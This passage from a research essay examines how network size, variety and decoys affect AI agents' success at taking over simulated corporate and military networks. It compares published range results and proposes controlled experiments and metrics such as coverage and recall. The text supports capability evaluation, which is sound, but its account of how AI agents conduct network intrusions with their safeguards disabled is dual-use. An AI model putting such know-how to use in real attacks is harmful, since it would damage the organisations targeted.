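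We can learn much less about size from Zero Energy. According to Zorz, the network is small and lacks real users, cloud login services and the old equipment that accumulates in most organisations. No security team was watching it, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored credentials. A real company's older machines and leftover accounts could give attackers more ways in, but they would also add to the clutter.

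GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so this range has little room left to show a higher success rate. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. More runs on the same network would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network. The two successful models still differ in time and cost. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A test of network size should therefore record the time and money each success takes, as well as the success rate.

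### Two ranges that differ in too many ways

Comparing results from two existing ranges can mislead, although it is much easier than building a large range. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on two networks: the simulated technology company from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, and a network from a military exercise involving a healthcare provider and a government agency.

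The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups. The defender, either the same model or the much smaller alias2-mini, had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker started. Each session lasted about six hours. With five groups, two defenders and two networks, there were 20 experiments.

| | Company network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
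| Hosts | About 20 | About 15 |
| Segments | 7 | 6 |
| Organisations | 1 | 2 |
| Windows accounts | One domain | A separate forest for each organisation |
| Barriers between segments | Described as flat | Isolated segments, independent firewall chains |
| Passwords | Some preset, some reused | No preset ones described |
| Time for an unopposed agent to take over | About 4 hours | About 48 hours over several sessions |
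| Experiments that ended in compromise | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The attackers always won on the larger network, but the preset passwords or the stronger barriers are far more likely explanations than a difference of five hosts. Several things changed together (confounding), so the results cannot show which of them mattered, or whether larger networks are easier to attack. Even the host counts are uncertain, because one attacker on the military network mapped about 40 hosts, more than twice the stated total.

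Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone determined who won. Their logs support the importance of barriers, since firewalls stopped one attacker on the military network from using valid credentials it had obtained. But the passwords differed along with the layout, and some defenders on the company network limited the damage by changing passwords before the attack. The researchers could have measured the two effects separately by adding preset passwords to the military network or removing them from the company one.

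The defender also made more difference than the win-or-lose results suggest. On the company network, attackers took over an average of 4.6 hosts when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. The researchers also classified results unevenly. They counted it as a compromise when one attacker took over two hosts on the company network, but as a successful defence when another took over two hosts on the military network after the defender had finished early.

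The main problem is that the twenty experiments cover only two networks, and any difference between those networks could explain the result. Twenty experiments are a reasonable sample of attacks, but repeating them on the same two networks would not have solved this problem.

### A test that would isolate size

To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to change the number of hosts and nothing else. They could start with an attack path through six hosts and keep its weaknesses, its firewall rules and the agent's starting point the same throughout. They would then add hosts to bring the total to 40, 200, 1,000 and 8,000. The added hosts would be patched machines of one kind that answer scans but offer no route to the goal. RangeBench already does something similar on a small scale.

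The six important hosts should have random addresses. If they always had the lowest ones, an agent that scanned in numerical order would find them early however large the network was. The number of subnets should stay the same at first, because each new firewall boundary changes what the agent can see. The router error in Zero Energy shows why the researchers should also check every successful attack for routes they did not plan.

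Variety needs its own series of tests. The researchers could keep the network at 1,000 hosts and divide the added machines into 1, 10 or 50 kinds of system, again without changing the attack path. In a third series, they could hold size and variety constant and change the number of hosts that look vulnerable but aren't. Changing all three at once would repeat the problem with the two defended ranges.

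Researchers would also have to decide how many tokens the agent may use. If the limit were the same on every network, an agent could fail on the largest one only because it ran out of tokens. If the limit grew in proportion to the number of hosts, a fall in success would instead point to poor records or poor choices. Running both versions would show how much of the difficulty an attacker could overcome by paying for more tokens. A third version could tell the agent which six hosts matter, but not how to attack them. If its success rate on 8,000 hosts then returned to its level on 40 hosts, its main problem would have been finding the right machines.

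This design can only show how size hurts an agent, because the added hosts never contain a way in. Testing the argument that size helps requires a second series in which every added host has the same small chance of a real weakness. Both arguments would be right if an agent did worse as hosts were added in the first series and better in the second, which might happen. The overall effect of size on a real network would then depend on how common its weaknesses are.

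The idea of varying the number of hosts is older than language-model agents. Researchers used to train attacking programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, mostly in simulators where enlarging a network could be as simple as changing a setting. But such a program typically chooses from a fixed list of actions and has no long tool output to read, so we can infer little about language-model agents from its results.

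Singer and colleagues based some of MHBench's network shapes on that earlier work. They also tried several strategies with Caldera, an attack tool that offers over 1,000 actions and doesn't use a language model. Only the most exhaustive strategy made any progress.

### What to measure

A success rate would show whether agents do worse on larger networks, but not why. On The Last Ones, for example, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled at around the eleventh. AISI could not tell from the scores whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Four further measures would help separate such causes.

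| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Hosts correctly identified ÷ hosts the agent could have reached |
| Repeated work | Tasks repeated without a new reason ÷ all tasks |
| Recall of earlier findings | Times the agent used a finding when it was needed ÷ times it was needed |
| Tokens per useful discovery | Tokens used ÷ discoveries that form part of a working route |

Measuring coverage, the share of the network's hosts that an agent discovered, helps avoid overstating the agent's success. An agent can control most of the hosts it has discovered and still have missed much of the network, as happened at the simulated technology company in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. The coverage calculation should leave out any host that firewalls hid from every position the agent held, since no scan could have found it.

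Repeated work is harder to define. An agent clearly wastes effort when it takes over a host it already controls, as Haiku 3.5 did on MHBench, but a second scan of the same subnet from a newly captured machine may show different hosts. An action should count as repeated work only if the agent has the same position, access and information as before, and no reason to think the host has changed.

To measure an agent's recall, researchers could plant a password that becomes useful 10,000, 100,000 or a million tokens after the agent first sees it. They should count only the runs in which the agent saw the password, so that they don't mistake poor searching for poor memory. When an agent fails to use a password it saw, they should also check whether the password is in its notes, to learn whether the agent needs better records or a better way of consulting them.

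The published scores for The Last Ones can be used to roughly estimate tokens per useful discovery. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with a limit of 100 million tokens, so it used at most about 4.5 million tokens per step. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, so it used at most about 9.1 million per step. These averages don't show when an agent slows down, so it would be better to record the tokens used between successive discoveries.

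The measures are most useful together. If coverage falls on the larger networks while recall stays high, the agent is running out of time or money for its search. If coverage stays high but recall falls and repeated work rises, the problem is the agent's record-keeping. If coverage and recall stay high and repeated work stays low, but the agent still fails more often, it is probably choosing the wrong hosts to attack or the wrong moment to stop searching.

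Researchers should also report each trial's results separately, not only combined across trials as in MHBench's asset totals. If each of five trials captured a different fifth of the assets, the combined total would be 100%, even though no single trial captured more than 20%. The combined figure is appropriate for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it can overstate what an attacker could do with only one chance before defenders react.

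### Runs, money and machines

The full MHBench comparison would take an estimated $270,000 and 937 days. A test of network size needs far fewer combinations, because one model in one scaffold would be enough to start with. Eight networks would cover four sizes, two further levels of variety and two further levels of false leads.

Each network needs more than the usual five or ten runs. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 60% to 30% requires about 42 runs per network, or 336 in total. At the median cost and time of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, these would cost about $56,000 and take 216 days one after another, or 11 days with 20 running at once. Runs on the largest network would presumably cost more, and the second series, with real weaknesses among the added hosts, would add to the total.

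Running the hosts could be a bigger obstacle than running the model. Twenty copies of an 8,000-host network would contain 160,000 hosts, far too many for most research groups to run as full virtual machines. They could use virtual machines for the attack path and some neighbouring hosts, and simulate the rest with small programs that return replies recorded from real systems, so that the agent still has realistic output to read.

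An agent might notice that the stand-ins are not real machines and ignore them, which would make the large network too easy. The researchers could check this by building the 200-host network twice, once with stand-ins and once with real machines. If the agent's success, coverage and token use were similar on both versions, they could use stand-ins in the larger networks with more confidence.
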